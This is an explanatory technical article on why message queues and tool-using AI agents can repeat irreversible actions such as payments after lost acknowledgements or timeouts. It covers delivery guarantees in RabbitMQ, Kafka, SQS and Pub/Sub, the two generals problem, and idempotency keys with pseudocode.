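# Duplicate Delivery in Message Queues and Repeated Irreversible Actions by AI Agents

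## Queues, tool-using agents and the lost acknowledgement

Duplicate delivery happens when a program receives the same message twice although the sender meant it to count once. Networks lose and delay messages, so a sender that gets no answer usually sends again, and sometimes the first copy had already arrived. Engineers who build on message queues have handled this for decades, mostly by making the second copy harmless. AI agents that pay bills, send emails and release software now face the same problem, often with actions that can't be undone.

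### Producer, broker, consumer

A message queue is software that stores messages from one program, the producer, until another program, the consumer, is ready to take them. The queue software is called the broker. The producer and consumer don't need to run at the same time. For example, a shop's website can accept orders all night while the billing program is down, and the billing program can process them in the morning.

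A message normally goes through these steps:

1. The producer sends the message to the broker, which stores it.
2. The broker hands the message to a consumer.
3. The consumer does the work, for instance charging a card.
4. The consumer sends back an acknowledgement, the reply that tells a sender or a queue that the other side has handled a message or request.
5. The broker deletes the message.

Suppose the consumer charges the card and crashes before step 4. The broker still holds an unacknowledged message, just as it would if the consumer had crashed before charging the card. The card could be charged twice if the broker sends the message to another consumer, or never charged if the broker deletes it.

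### How an agent pays an invoice

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". It warns that usage has not settled, and some people treat the model's instructions and tool descriptions as a separate layer called scaffolding. For following an invoice, the broad sense of "harness" is enough. It means the program around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and handles errors.

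A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function or use an outside service. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything itself; other code performs the operation and feeds the result back into the conversation.

Now give an agent a small job. It must pay a supplier's $500 invoice once and email the receipt once.

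1. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, including one for payments and one for email.
2. The model produces a tool call for the payment tool, with the supplier's name and the amount.
3. The harness sends a request over the network to a payment service and waits.
4. The payment service moves the $500 and replies with a receipt.
5. The harness adds the receipt to the conversation and runs the model again. The model produces a second tool call, this time for the email.

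The trouble starts at step 3. If the harness sets a time limit and it expires before the receipt arrives, the model gets an error message instead. That message is the model's only information about what happened at the payment service.

### Three explanations for silence

The request may never have arrived. It may have arrived and succeeded, with only the reply going missing. Or the payment service may be slow and still working. What the agent should do next depends entirely on which of these is true:

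| What happened to the payment request | If the agent stops | If the agent sends it again |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the payment service | The supplier gets nothing | The supplier gets $500 |
| It succeeded, but the reply went missing | The supplier gets $500 | The supplier gets $1,000 |
| The payment service is still working on it | The supplier gets $500, a little later | The supplier gets $1,000, once both payments land |

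*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents whose tools fail in controlled ways, defines this ambiguity precisely. The outcome state *s* is the hidden fact about the request, and *o* is the response the agent sees. Two outcome states *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for *o* if they produce *o* with the same probability, P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and if every query the agent makes before the payment becomes visible returns the same answer under both. All three rows of the table are observation-equivalent for a timeout. A server error can be just as uninformative, since a service may carry out the request and then fail while composing its reply.

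Checking with the payment service helps if it finds the payment. Finding no payment is weaker evidence, because a request still in progress has left no record yet. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests agents with this problem in mind. It replays each decision an agent makes after a timeout in every hidden world that fits what the agent saw, because a retry that looks sensible in one world creates a duplicate in another.

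### Two generals and a messenger

Adding more confirmations would not fix this. The payment service could ask the harness to confirm that the reply arrived, and the harness could ask for confirmation of that, but the last message could always be lost. Computer scientists showed this in the 1970s with a story about an army, which Jim Gray popularised in 1978.

Two divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but cannot rely on B until B's acknowledgement comes back. B knows this, so B cannot rely on A until A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on.

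Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove by induction that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack. If no messages are delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since both generals attack or neither does, the other must attack even if that message is lost. Then *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. The result holds even if every message arrives, because the messenger might have failed to deliver one.

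Despite this proof, an agent can pay an invoice exactly once if the network eventually lets messages through. Dahlin's lecture notes for a University of Texas systems course list exactly-once behaviour and moving $100 from one account to another among the things people want from two machines, then present the generals as the obstacle. But paying an invoice is easier than a joint attack because nothing has to happen simultaneously. The agent needs the payment to happen once and needs to find out eventually that it did, but the payment service never needs to know that the agent found out. It is enough for the agent to repeat its request until it gets an answer, and for the service not to pay again when it gets a repeat.

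The payment service does share one of the generals' difficulties, because the sender of the last message never learns whether it arrived. The service therefore cannot be sure that its reply got through and must be ready to receive the same request again.

### Calling a procedure on another machine

The harness's request to the payment service closely resembles a remote procedure call, in which a program runs a procedure on another machine as though it were local. The caller sends the arguments over the network, then waits for the other machine to run the procedure and return the results. Birrell and Nelson (1984) built such a system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and described it in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*. They wanted remote calls to behave as much like local ones as possible. But remote calls can fail in a way that local ones can't, because one machine can crash while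 the other keeps running.

Under their guarantee, if the call returns, the procedure ran exactly once. If the caller gets an exception (an error signal) because of a crash or a communication failure, the procedure ran either once or not at all. The caller can't tell from the exception which of these happened, or whether the server crashed or the network failed.

In Birrell and Nelson's design, every call carries an identifier made of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only goes up. The caller's machine keeps retransmitting the call until it gets an acknowledgement, and the result counts as one. The server keeps a table with the last sequence number from each caller and discards any call whose number is not higher, so a retransmitted call does not run twice. The server can delete an idle caller's entry once stray retransmissions are no longer a risk; Birrell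 and Nelson suggest waiting five minutes.

This protection covers only the copies the system itself makes. If the calling program catches the exception and retries the call, the new attempt gets a new sequence number, and the server runs it as a new call.

Birrell and Nelson also set no time limit on a call. While the server is busy, the caller's machine sends it small probe messages, and the caller keeps waiting as long as the server's communication software answers them. A slow payment would not look like a failed one under this design. The third row of the table applies to callers that do set limits. Lampson (1993), in *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, treats a timeout as a kind of crash. The protocol gives up and reports failure, although the message may already have arrived or may still arrive.

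### What a sender can choose

Engineers classify delivery guarantees by how many times a message can arrive. Under at-most-once delivery, a message never arrives twice but may not arrive at all. At-least-once delivery guarantees that a message will arrive, possibly more than once. A University of Washington lecture classifies Birrell and Nelson's protocol as at-most-once. Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) documents a remote procedure call system with at-least-once delivery. Programmers who use it have to write idempotent procedures, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not.

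A sender working alone can aim for either promise but not both. It can't tell a lost request from a lost reply, because it receives nothing in either case, so it has to do the same thing in both. If it sends again, the receiver may get the request twice, and if it stops, the receiver may never get it.

Deciding at random whether to retry cannot rule out both duplicates and omissions. Let *q* be the probability that the unacknowledged request took effect or still will, and let the sender retry with probability *p*. Assuming the second attempt gets through, the chance of a duplicate is *pq* and the chance of an omission is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Both can be zero only when *q* is 0 or 1, meaning the outcome was never in doubt. If *q* is 0.9, a sender that always retries pays the supplier twice in 90% of these cases, and one that never retries leaves the invoice unpaid in 10%. Retrying until an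 answer arrives gives at-least-once delivery, while never retrying gives at-most-once delivery, provided that the network does not duplicate messages itself. Stopping after three tries gives neither guarantee, because it can still result in a duplicate or an omission.

The company wants an exactly-once effect, meaning that the required change happens once, however many times the agent sends the request. Following Li, let *x* be the number of times the payment takes effect during the whole run, including any payment later reversed. The target is *x* = 1. A double payment followed by a refund gives *x* = 2 and counts as a duplicate effect, even though the supplier ends up with the right sum.

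To handle each message exactly once, the receiver needs a record that survives a crash. Lampson reasons that without one, a receiver that gets a message after a crash cannot tell whether it has already handled it, so the designer must choose between handling some messages twice and losing some. Lampson thought that losing them was usually the lesser evil, because messages with idempotent effects are rare. A lasting record removes the need to choose. Each message carries an identifier, the sender repeats the message until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver accepts each identifier only once.

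### Who can rule out the second payment

The next question is whether the network, the broker, the harness or the payment service should keep the record. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the standard answer, known as the end-to-end argument. If a function needs knowledge that only the applications at the two ends of a connection have, the communication system between them cannot provide that function completely, although it may provide a partial version that improves performance.

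Saltzer and colleagues use duplicate suppression as one of their examples. A network can filter out copies that it made itself, but not a new request that an application sends after timing out, because the network treats that request as a different message. In their example, a user gets no response from a remote computer and logs in a second time. Only the application on the remote computer can detect that the two logins are one person trying twice. If the application needs a way to catch these duplicates anyway, the same mechanism can also catch the network's duplicates.

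They make a similar point about acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation whenever it delivered a message to a machine. Application programmers found little use for it. They wanted to know whether the machine had acted on the message, because a lot can go wrong between delivery and action. Only the target application can confirm that it acted. For the invoice, the useful confirmation is that $500 has moved, not that the request reached the payment company's servers.

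Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and admit that identifying the ends takes care. In an agent, the sending end is especially easy to misidentify. The harness can filter its own retransmissions, but if the model receives a timeout message and produces a second tool call, the harness treats that call as new work. The receiving end is clearer because the payment service is where the money moves. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors adds trust to the considerations for deciding where a function belongs. Trust also matters here because the agent's owner neither runs the payment service nor sees its records, and has to rely on it to reject the repeated request.

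However, the payment service cannot do this on its own. Two requests to pay the same supplier $500 might be one invoice sent twice or two months' invoices for the same amount, and the service cannot tell which from the requests alone. Saltzer and colleagues mention a storage system, SWALLOW, that avoids this problem because every write names an object and a version, so a second write with the same name and version must be a repeat. A payment needs an idempotency key, a label from the sender that serves the same purpose.

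Not every service accepts an idempotency key. Li built simulated services to follow common industry practice, and their billing tool accepts a key but their mail tool does not. An agent can safely repeat the $500 charge with its original key, but repeating the request to email the receipt sends the recipient a second copy.

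## How message queues come to deliver a message twice

When the $500 payment goes through a queue, the accounting program is the producer. It sends a message with the invoice to a broker, and a worker program takes the message and calls the payment service. The broker acknowledges the message to the producer, and the worker acknowledges it to the broker. The supplier can be paid twice if either acknowledgement is lost, if a worker is merely slow, or if one of the broker's machines fails.

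### The producer sends it again

Suppose the broker stores the message, but the connection drops before the broker's reply reaches the accounting program. RabbitMQ, a widely used open-source broker, calls this reply a publisher confirm. According to RabbitMQ's *Reliability Guide*, a producer that recovers from a lost connection should resend every message for which it received no confirm. Some of those messages will already be in the queue.

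The broker then holds two messages and delivers each once. Features that control redelivery (the broker handing over the same message again) don't prevent this kind of duplicate, because the broker treats the two as separate messages. To detect the duplicate, the broker needs a label from the producer that stays the same across both attempts.

### Acknowledge before the work, or after it

If a worker makes a payment and crashes before acknowledging the message, the broker delivers the message again and the charge is repeated, as with the shop's billing program. Paying before acknowledging therefore gives at-least-once delivery. Acknowledging first gives at-most-once delivery, because the broker deletes the message on acknowledgment, and if the worker then crashes, the payment is never made.

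RabbitMQ lets the programmer choose between automatic and manual acknowledgement. In automatic mode, it counts a message as delivered as soon as it writes the message to the network connection, before the worker has done anything. RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* describes this mode as unsafe because, if the connection breaks, any message on it is lost. In manual mode, RabbitMQ waits for the worker's acknowledgement and puts the message back in the queue if the connection closes first.

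In Apache Kafka, the same choice is easy to miss because it is a default setting. Kafka keeps messages in a log instead of deleting them one by one, and each message has a numbered position called an offset. A consumer acknowledges messages by committing an offset, which marks everything up to that point as handled. By default, Kafka's client software may commit offsets automatically, whether or not the application has processed the messages. *Bufstream 0.1.0* (Kingsbury, 2024), a report for the testing company Jepsen, describes how a consumer can fetch messages, mark them as committed and crash before processing them, so that they are effectively lost. Confluent, a company that sells Kafka services, had written that Kafka guarantees at-least-once delivery by default, which Kingsbury calls untrue. An engineer who accepts the risk of double payments to avoid missing any can still miss one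 unless they turn off automatic commits.

The order wouldn't matter if the worker could pay and acknowledge in a single step that either happens completely or not at all. A database can do this when it holds both records. But the $500 moves in the payment company's systems and the acknowledgement goes to the broker, so there is always a moment when one has happened and the other hasn't.

### A 42-second payment on a 30-second lease

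A worker can lose its message by being slow as well as by crashing. The broker receives no signal in either case, so it has to limit how long it waits. In Amazon SQS, the queue service of the cloud company AWS, this limit is the visibility timeout. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* describes the message as temporarily invisible, meaning that it stays in the queue while one consumer works on it, but other consumers can't receive it. The timeout starts when SQS delivers the message and lasts 30 seconds by default. If the consumer hasn't deleted the message by then, SQS makes it available again.

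Now suppose that the payment service is slow. Each payment job takes 42 seconds, and the money moves at the end.

- **Second 0:** Worker A receives the message and calls the payment service.
- **Second 30:** A's timeout expires. Worker B receives the message and makes its own call.
- **Second 42:** A's payment goes through, and A asks SQS to delete the message.
- **Second 60:** B's timeout expires. Worker C receives the message.
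- **Second 72:** B's payment goes through. The supplier now has $1,000.

A's deletion at second 42 didn't stop this because B's delivery had made A's receipt handle out of date. A worker must present this code to delete a message, and SQS issues a new one each time it delivers the message. With an old handle like A's, according to AWS's *DeleteMessage*, "the request will succeed, but the message might not be deleted."

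If deletions with old handles have no effect, no worker in this example can delete the message, because each one finishes 12 seconds after the next has taken it and made the earlier handle old. Another payment starts every 30 seconds until the message reaches a retry limit or gets too old for the queue to keep. If only A is slow and B takes 5 seconds, B deletes the message at second 35 with a valid handle, and the supplier gets $1,000 in total.

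A 60-second timeout would have prevented the episode, but it would also slow recovery, because a worker that crashes at second 1 leaves the invoice untouched for another 59 seconds. When job times are hard to predict, AWS recommends a heartbeat: the worker starts with a shorter timeout, such as two minutes, and keeps extending it while the job runs, up to 12 hours from the first receipt. Heartbeats help with slow jobs, but not when a worker freezes or loses its connection to SQS after calling the payment service. The heartbeats then stop, and SQS delivers the message to another worker even though the first payment request is already on its way.

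AWS doesn't guarantee that a standard SQS queue will deliver a message only once within the visibility timeout, so the queue may deliver it twice even if the worker finishes on time.

RabbitMQ has a longer time limit for acknowledgements. The default is 30 minutes, according to AWS, which also hosts RabbitMQ for customers, so a 42-second payment would finish well within it. But RabbitMQ also takes messages back when it loses contact with a worker. RabbitMQ's *Quorum Queues* describes how this works for quorum queues, the replicated type that RabbitMQ recommends for important data. If a network failure cuts off the broker machine that a worker is connected to, a quorum queue waits 60 seconds by default and then makes that worker's messages available to others, even though the worker may be healthy and still processing the payment.

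Kingsbury demonstrated the danger in 2014 on the blog Aphyr by using a RabbitMQ queue as a lock that only one client should hold at a time. After a series of 100-second network partitions, the recorded operations were no longer consistent with a working lock. RabbitMQ has changed a great deal since then, but holding a message is still weak evidence that no other client is acting on it.

### When one of the broker's machines fails

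Brokers usually keep copies of each message on several machines so that one failure doesn't lose it. If an SQS server is unavailable when a worker deletes a message, the copy on that server remains, and SQS may deliver it again later. AWS describes this as rare, but the worker can't prevent it. A worker can make the payment and delete the message on time, get a success response, and still receive the message again.

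RabbitMQ's quorum queues are stricter. One machine, the leader, handles every change to the queue and copies it to the others. The producer gets a confirm only after a majority of the machines have stored the message. If the leader fails, the remaining machines elect a new one, and confirmed messages survive unless a majority of the machines is permanently lost. But if the old leader failed before receiving a worker's acknowledgement, the new leader delivers the message again. The producer also sends its message again if the leader failed while the confirm was on its way back.

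These designs accept duplicates in order to avoid losing messages, but some products have lost messages anyway. Jepsen tests such products by running real clusters, pausing or killing processes, cutting network links and comparing the results with the product's guarantees. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, tested JetStream, a message system with an at-least-once guarantee, and found that it could lose messages it had acknowledged. One reason was that JetStream wrote data to disk every two minutes instead of before each acknowledgement, so a coordinated power failure could wipe out acknowledged messages. Version 0.1.2 of Bufstream, a Kafka-compatible system, lost 240 records from committed transactions in a 100-second test, and such losses happened regularly even without injected faults. Its developers fixed the bug before any customer upgraded to that version.

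No comparable independent evidence exists for some of the most popular queues. Jepsen's list of published analyses has no entry for SQS or Google Pub/Sub, and the guarantees described here for those two are the vendors' own claims. Jepsen's RabbitMQ entry dates from 2014. Its only report devoted to Kafka dates from 2013, although Kingsbury also tested Kafka for the Bufstream report.

### What "exactly once" covers

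Several queues offer a feature with "exactly once" in its name. Each one removes some repeats and leaves others.

SQS has a second queue type, FIFO (first in, first out), which preserves the order of messages and filters out repeated sends. The producer attaches a deduplication ID to each message. If the same ID arrives again within five minutes, SQS acknowledges the second message but doesn't deliver it, even if a worker has already deleted the first. AWS's *Using the message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* gives the example of an in-car device that loses its mobile signal before it gets an acknowledgement. If the device resends after more than five minutes, SQS treats the message as new.

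A producer can also let SQS generate the ID. AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* explains that SQS then uses a SHA-256 hash of the message body as the ID. This is risky for invoices because two separate invoices with identical text get the same ID, and SQS discards the second if it arrives within five minutes. If the producer adds a retry counter to the text, two attempts at one invoice get different IDs, and SQS delivers both. AWS recommends explicit IDs in both situations.

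The FIFO queue would not have helped Worker A. One condition that AWS's *Amazon SNS message deduplication for FIFO topics* lists for exactly-once delivery and processing is that the consumer processes and deletes the message before the visibility timeout expires. Worker A's job takes 42 seconds and the timeout is 30 seconds, so Worker B still receives the message.

Google Pub/Sub offers exactly-once delivery as an option, which rules out duplicates but not redeliveries. Google Cloud's *Exactly-once delivery* defines a duplicate as a message that Pub/Sub sends again after a successful acknowledgement or before the acknowledgement deadline. A message sent again after the deadline is a redelivery, which Google considers valid behaviour.

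With a 30-second deadline, Worker B would therefore still start at second 30. At second 42, Worker A's acknowledgement would fail with an error because its acknowledgement ID had expired. With the option off, Pub/Sub would have returned OK. The error helps identify the problem, but by then A would have moved $500 and B would be about to move another $500.

Google's promise also applies only when subscribers connect to the service in the same region. If a producer publishes the same invoice twice, Pub/Sub gives the two messages different IDs and delivers both. The option works only when consumers request messages ("pull"), not when Pub/Sub sends them ("push"). In push delivery, the consumer's reply serves as its acknowledgement, and the consumer can't find out whether Pub/Sub received it. Google also tells consumers to record their progress on each message and to use that record when an acknowledgement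 fails. Because the record is kept outside the queue, the exactly-once feature still depends on the application to avoid repeating work.

According to its guides, RabbitMQ delivers messages at least once to applications that use acknowledgements, and consumers should be idempotent. RabbitMQ sets a "redelivered" flag on any message it has put back in the queue. If the flag is absent, no consumer has seen that message before. A worker can therefore limit a resource-intensive duplicate check to flagged messages, but this would be a mistake for payments. If a producer sends the same message twice, RabbitMQ treats the copies as separate messages, and the second can arrive without a flag.

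| Queue | Repeats it filters out | Repeats that can still reach a worker |
|---|---|---|
| SQS standard | None reliably | Repeated sends, expired timeouts, copies that survived deletion |
| SQS FIFO | Repeated sends with the same ID within five minutes | Later sends, expired timeouts |
| RabbitMQ | None, but it flags its own redeliveries | Repeated sends, lost connections, expired timeouts |
| Pub/Sub with exactly-once delivery | Repeats before the deadline or after a successful acknowledgement, within one region | Repeated publishing by the producer, expired deadlines |
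| Kafka with transactions | The client's automatic retries; repeated results inside Kafka | Any message whose transaction did not commit |

### Kafka's transactions

Kafka goes furthest, because it can treat reading a message and writing the result as one step. It builds this from two mechanisms.

The idempotent producer prevents duplicates when a confirmation is lost. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* explains that the broker gives each producer an ID, and the producer sends a sequence number with every message. If the client software resends message 7 because it got no reply, the broker recognises the number and doesn't add a second copy to the log. Like Birrell and Nelson's sequence numbers for remote calls, these numbers don't catch an invoice that the application itself sends again.

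Kafka transactions handle crashes between work and acknowledgement. A transaction contains the messages a program writes and the offsets of the messages it has read. If the transaction commits, the new messages become visible and the offsets advance. If it aborts, the offsets don't change, and consumers set to "read committed" don't see the new messages. Consumers using the default setting, "read uncommitted", can still see them. A program that reads orders from one Kafka log and writes totals to another can crash at any point, restart and still count each order once, if its programmers follow the rules carefully.

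Paying an invoice is different because the payment happens outside Kafka. Suppose the worker reads the invoice, calls the payment service, writes "paid" to a Kafka log and crashes before committing. Kafka aborts the transaction, so the "paid" message disappears and the offset doesn't advance. This is how Kafka is designed to work, but the supplier keeps the $500. The next worker reads the same invoice and finds no sign of a payment. AxonOps' *Delivery Semantics*, documentation from a vendor of Kafka tools, states that the destination must be idempotent or take part in transactions. A typical payment service can't join a Kafka transaction, so it would have to be idempotent.

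Even inside Kafka, Jepsen found a flaw. Kingsbury pieced together the following events from network recordings of a Bufstream test:

1. A producer asked one server to commit a transaction and got no prompt reply.
2. The client software quietly sent the request to another server, which replied OK.
3. The producer moved on. In a later transaction, it wrote one record.
4. The original commit request finally took effect and committed the transaction that happened to be open, with that one record in it.
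5. The producer wrote two more records and then aborted the transaction.

The abort removed only the last two records. Fifteen reads returned the first record, which the producer had also tried to cancel. Bufstream had followed Kafka's protocol, and the fault was in the protocol. Commit requests didn't identify which of a producer's transactions they were for, so a late request could commit an unrelated transaction. Like the slow payment in the previous section's table, the request arrived after the sender had stopped waiting for it.

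Kafka's developers have since changed this. Apache Kafka's *KIP-890*, a design proposal, describes how delayed messages can violate exactly-once guarantees. It proposes increasing a number called the producer epoch with every transaction, so that servers can recognise and reject late requests from earlier transactions. Conduktor's *What is EndTxn?* dates the change to Kafka 4.0. Late or repeated messages between Kafka's own servers remained a risk, which Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228*, an accepted follow-up, addresses.

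Kingsbury also found that after an aborted transaction, a consumer usually continued to later messages instead of rereading the same ones. In a five-minute test without injected faults, it continued 17,048 times and went back 2,221 times (about 12% of the total), often to a point before the start of the aborted transaction. Kafka's developers replied that this was intentional and that programmers should rewind the consumer themselves. If they don't, an invoice in an aborted transaction can go unpaid.

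### How often it happens

Few operators have published their duplicate rates. The best-known figure comes from Segment, a company that collects usage data from apps and websites. In *Delivering billions of messages exactly once*, a 2017 engineering article, Segment reported that about 0.6% of the events arriving within a four-week window were duplicates. Segment attributed these to lost replies. For example, a phone sends events from a bus, the bus enters a tunnel before the server's response arrives, and the app sends the events again.

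At a duplicate rate of 0.6%, a company that paid 10,000 invoices a month, each for $500, would make about 60 extra payments a month, worth $30,000. That rate is probably too high for payments, because accounting software in a data centre loses its connection less often than a phone on a bus.

Segment now belongs to Twilio, and Twilio's *Handling Duplicate Data* guarantees that 99% of a customer's data will be free of duplicates within roughly 24 hours. Taken literally, this is a weak guarantee, because data with 0.6% duplicates would meet it without any filter. The same page also describes the aim as dropping 99% of the duplicates, which would reduce 60 extra payments a month to fewer than one.

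A broker can also redeliver a message after the subscriber has successfully acknowledged it. Singh (2020), in *Same message is getting published to subscriber multiple times*, asked a Pub/Sub discussion group why this had happened. Kamal Aboul-Hosn replied that it tends to happen less than 0.5% of the time for a well-behaved subscriber. His figure is a rule of thumb for ordinary subscriptions, not a published measurement, and it predates Google's exactly-once option.

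The two numbers can't be combined into a general duplicate rate, because Segment counted repeated sends and Aboul-Hosn was describing repeated deliveries. Neither figure includes duplicates caused by workers that crash or run past their timeouts, and the rate of those depends mostly on the worker. For example, a queue with a 30-second timeout and 42-second jobs has a duplicate rate of 100%.

### Retry limits and dead letter queues

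Some messages fail every time, perhaps because the invoice has a malformed account number. Without a limit on delivery attempts, the broker would deliver such a message forever. Once a message reaches the limit, the broker can move it to a dead letter queue, a separate queue where engineers can inspect failed messages.

In SQS, the limit is a setting called maxReceiveCount. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* advises setting it high enough to allow for sufficient retries. If the limit is five in the earlier example of 42-second payments, workers receive the message at seconds 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120, and each of them pays. SQS then moves the message to the dead letter queue because AWS counts every expired timeout as a failed receive, even though the supplier has received $2,500.

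Setting the limit to one would prevent those extra payments, but AWS advises against it. A lower limit makes duplicates less likely and missed messages more likely, without eliminating either risk. AWS's *Avoiding inconsistent message processing in Amazon SQS* explains that SQS sometimes records a delivery that the consumer never received. With a limit of one, SQS does not retry such a message, and the invoice goes unpaid until someone looks in the dead letter queue.

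RabbitMQ's quorum queues have had a default delivery limit of 20 since version 4.0. A crashed worker or a lost connection counts towards the limit, but since version 4.3 an expired consumer timeout doesn't. A worker that pays an invoice but always acknowledges the message too late could therefore receive the same invoice indefinitely. RabbitMQ discards a message that exceeds the limit unless someone has configured a destination for dead letters.

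Moving a message to a dead letter queue can also create duplicates. By default, RabbitMQ transfers dead letters at most once and can lose them on the way. Its safer option keeps the original until the destination confirms receipt and resends it if no confirmation comes, so the dead letter queue can receive the same message more than once.

Once engineers have fixed whatever was wrong, they can use a function that AWS calls redrive to send messages from the dead letter queue back to their original queue. According to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, when SQS moves a message into a FIFO dead letter queue, it replaces the producer's deduplication ID with the message's own ID. A worker that relies on the original ID to recognise repeats may not recognise the redriven copy. Before redriving the message, an engineer needs to check with the payment company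 whether the $500 has already moved, because a message in the dead letter queue looks the same whether the workers paid five times or never.

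## How idempotency keys make a repeated request harmless

If the payment service ignored repeated requests, an engineer could redrive the stuck invoice without checking first, and an agent could safely retry after a timeout. Some operations are already safe to repeat, but others, including payments, need an idempotency key.

### Setting a status and adding $500

A function *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*, so applying it a second time changes nothing. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, because the status is the same whether it is set once or ten times. Adding $500 to the supplier's balance is not, because doing it twice adds $1,000.

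In mathematics, "idempotent" applies only to functions that can take their own output as input, such as the absolute value. Jessitron (2013), in *Idempotence in math and computing*, points out that this definition isn't much use in programming. Programmers use the term more loosely, to mean that repeating an operation has no additional effect. This matches the mathematical sense if the input is everything the receiving system has stored and the function is the change that one request makes to it.

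An engineer can make a payment idempotent by giving it a name. Helland (2012), in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, uses the example of a $1 billion withdrawal. Withdrawing $1 billion is not idempotent, but processing "withdrawal XYZ" for $1 billion, if it hasn't already gone through, is. To write this as a function, let *K* be the set of names that the payment service has already processed. A $500 payment named *k* then has two cases:

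- If *k* is not in *K*, *p*(*b*, *K*) = (*b* + 500, *K* ∪ {*k*}).
- If *k* is in *K*, *p*(*b*, *K*) = (*b*, *K*).

After one application, *k* is in *K*, so *p*(*p*(*b*, *K*)) = *p*(*b*, *K*). The name *k* is the idempotency key.

The key also helps when other requests arrive between the original and its copy, which the formal definition doesn't cover because its equation describes two applications in a row. Suppose one request sets an invoice to "paid", an accountant then sets it to "disputed", and a delayed copy of the first request sets it back to "paid". Both operations are idempotent, but the final status is wrong. If the first request had carried a key, the service would have recognised the late copy and left the status alone.

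Idempotency keys don't restore the order of requests, though. In a counterexample from the newsletter dtornow225, a worker crashes before acknowledging a message, and the queue redelivers it after later messages. An account can then go overdrawn even though the requests carry keys, for example if a $500 payment goes through before the deposit meant to fund it.

### Why the receiver has to expect repeats

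Helland, who has worked on transaction systems since 1978, argues that programmers should assume a network delivers each message "zero or more times". TCP, the protocol used for most internet traffic, delivers bytes exactly once and in order, but only between two running processes. If either process crashes or the connection closes, the guarantee ends and the application has to work out what happened.

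Like Saltzer and colleagues, Helland warns against relying on the network's own acknowledgement. In Helland's example, a FedEx package's arrival in Memphis doesn't guarantee that your grandmother will get her chocolates. The sender has to keep repeating a request until the program that does the work answers, so Helland concludes that every request must be idempotent.

This is harder in large services because they run on many servers. In one of Helland's examples, a server does the work but its reply is lost, and the retry reaches a different server, which does the work again. To prevent this, all the servers need to check the same list of keys, because the second server has no access to a list kept in the first one's memory.

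HTTP, the protocol that web services use, classifies its request types, or methods, by whether they are idempotent. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) summarises the current standard, RFC 9110, under which the idempotent methods include GET (read), PUT (replace) and DELETE, but not POST or PATCH. POST is the usual method for creating something new, such as a payment. An earlier version of the standard, which Nottingham quotes, forbids intermediary servers from automatically retrying non-idempotent requests. It allows browsers and other clients to do so only if they have a way to know that a repeat is safe. An idempotency key can provide one if the service supports it.

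### The receiver's algorithm

The client generates the key, usually a long random string, and sends the same key with every attempt at the same payment. The following pseudocode simplifies a design from Brandur Leach's *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*:

```
pay(account, key, parameters):
 1   record = find(account, key)
 2   if there is no record:
 3       insert (account, key, parameters, "running")
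 4       if the database rejects the insert: return "in progress"
 5   else if record.parameters differ from parameters:
 6       return "key already used"
 7   else if record.status is "running": return "in progress"
 8   else: return record.response
 9   response = move the money
10   save response in the record; set its status to "finished"
11   return response
```

This makes a retry safe in each of the three cases that can cause a timeout. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the service pays. If the reply was lost, line 8 returns a copy of it. If the service is still working, line 7 returns an instruction to wait. The agent can therefore retry without knowing which of these happened.

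Line 4 matters when two requests with the same key arrive at almost the same time, which can happen when a broker gives the same invoice to two workers. The line relies on a uniqueness constraint, a database rule that rejects a second row with the same account and key.

| Step | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the key and finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Looks up the key and finds nothing |
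| 3 | Inserts a record | |
| 4 | | Tries to insert a record; the database rejects it |
| 5 | Moves the $500 | Returns "in progress" |
| 6 | Saves the response | |
| 7 | | The client retries and gets A's response |

Without the constraint, both inserts would succeed and the supplier would get $1,000. Looking up the key first doesn't prevent this, because both lookups happen before either insert.

### A crash between the payment and the record

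If the server crashes after line 9 but before line 10, the $500 has moved, but the record still has the status "running". A crash just before line 9 leaves the same record, but no money has moved. When the server restarts, it can't tell from its records whether the payment happened, which is the same problem the agent had originally.

If a record stays "running" forever, every retry gets "in progress" and someone has to investigate. Leach's design avoids this by letting another attempt take over after a set time. In the simplified version above, that attempt would run line 9 again and make a second payment. Moving the insert after the payment wouldn't help, because a crash between the two would leave a payment with no key.

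A database transaction removes the gap if the service keeps its keys and its account balances in the same database:

```
begin transaction
    insert the key and parameters
    add $500 to the supplier's balance
    save the response with the key
commit
```

The database applies all three changes or none of them. If the server crashes before the commit, neither the key nor the $500 survives, and a retry starts from the beginning. If it crashes after the commit, both survive, and a retry gets the saved response. Two simultaneous requests are also safe, because in a Postgres database the second insert waits for the first transaction to finish. If that transaction commits, the database rejects the second insert, and if it fails, the second request goes ahead.

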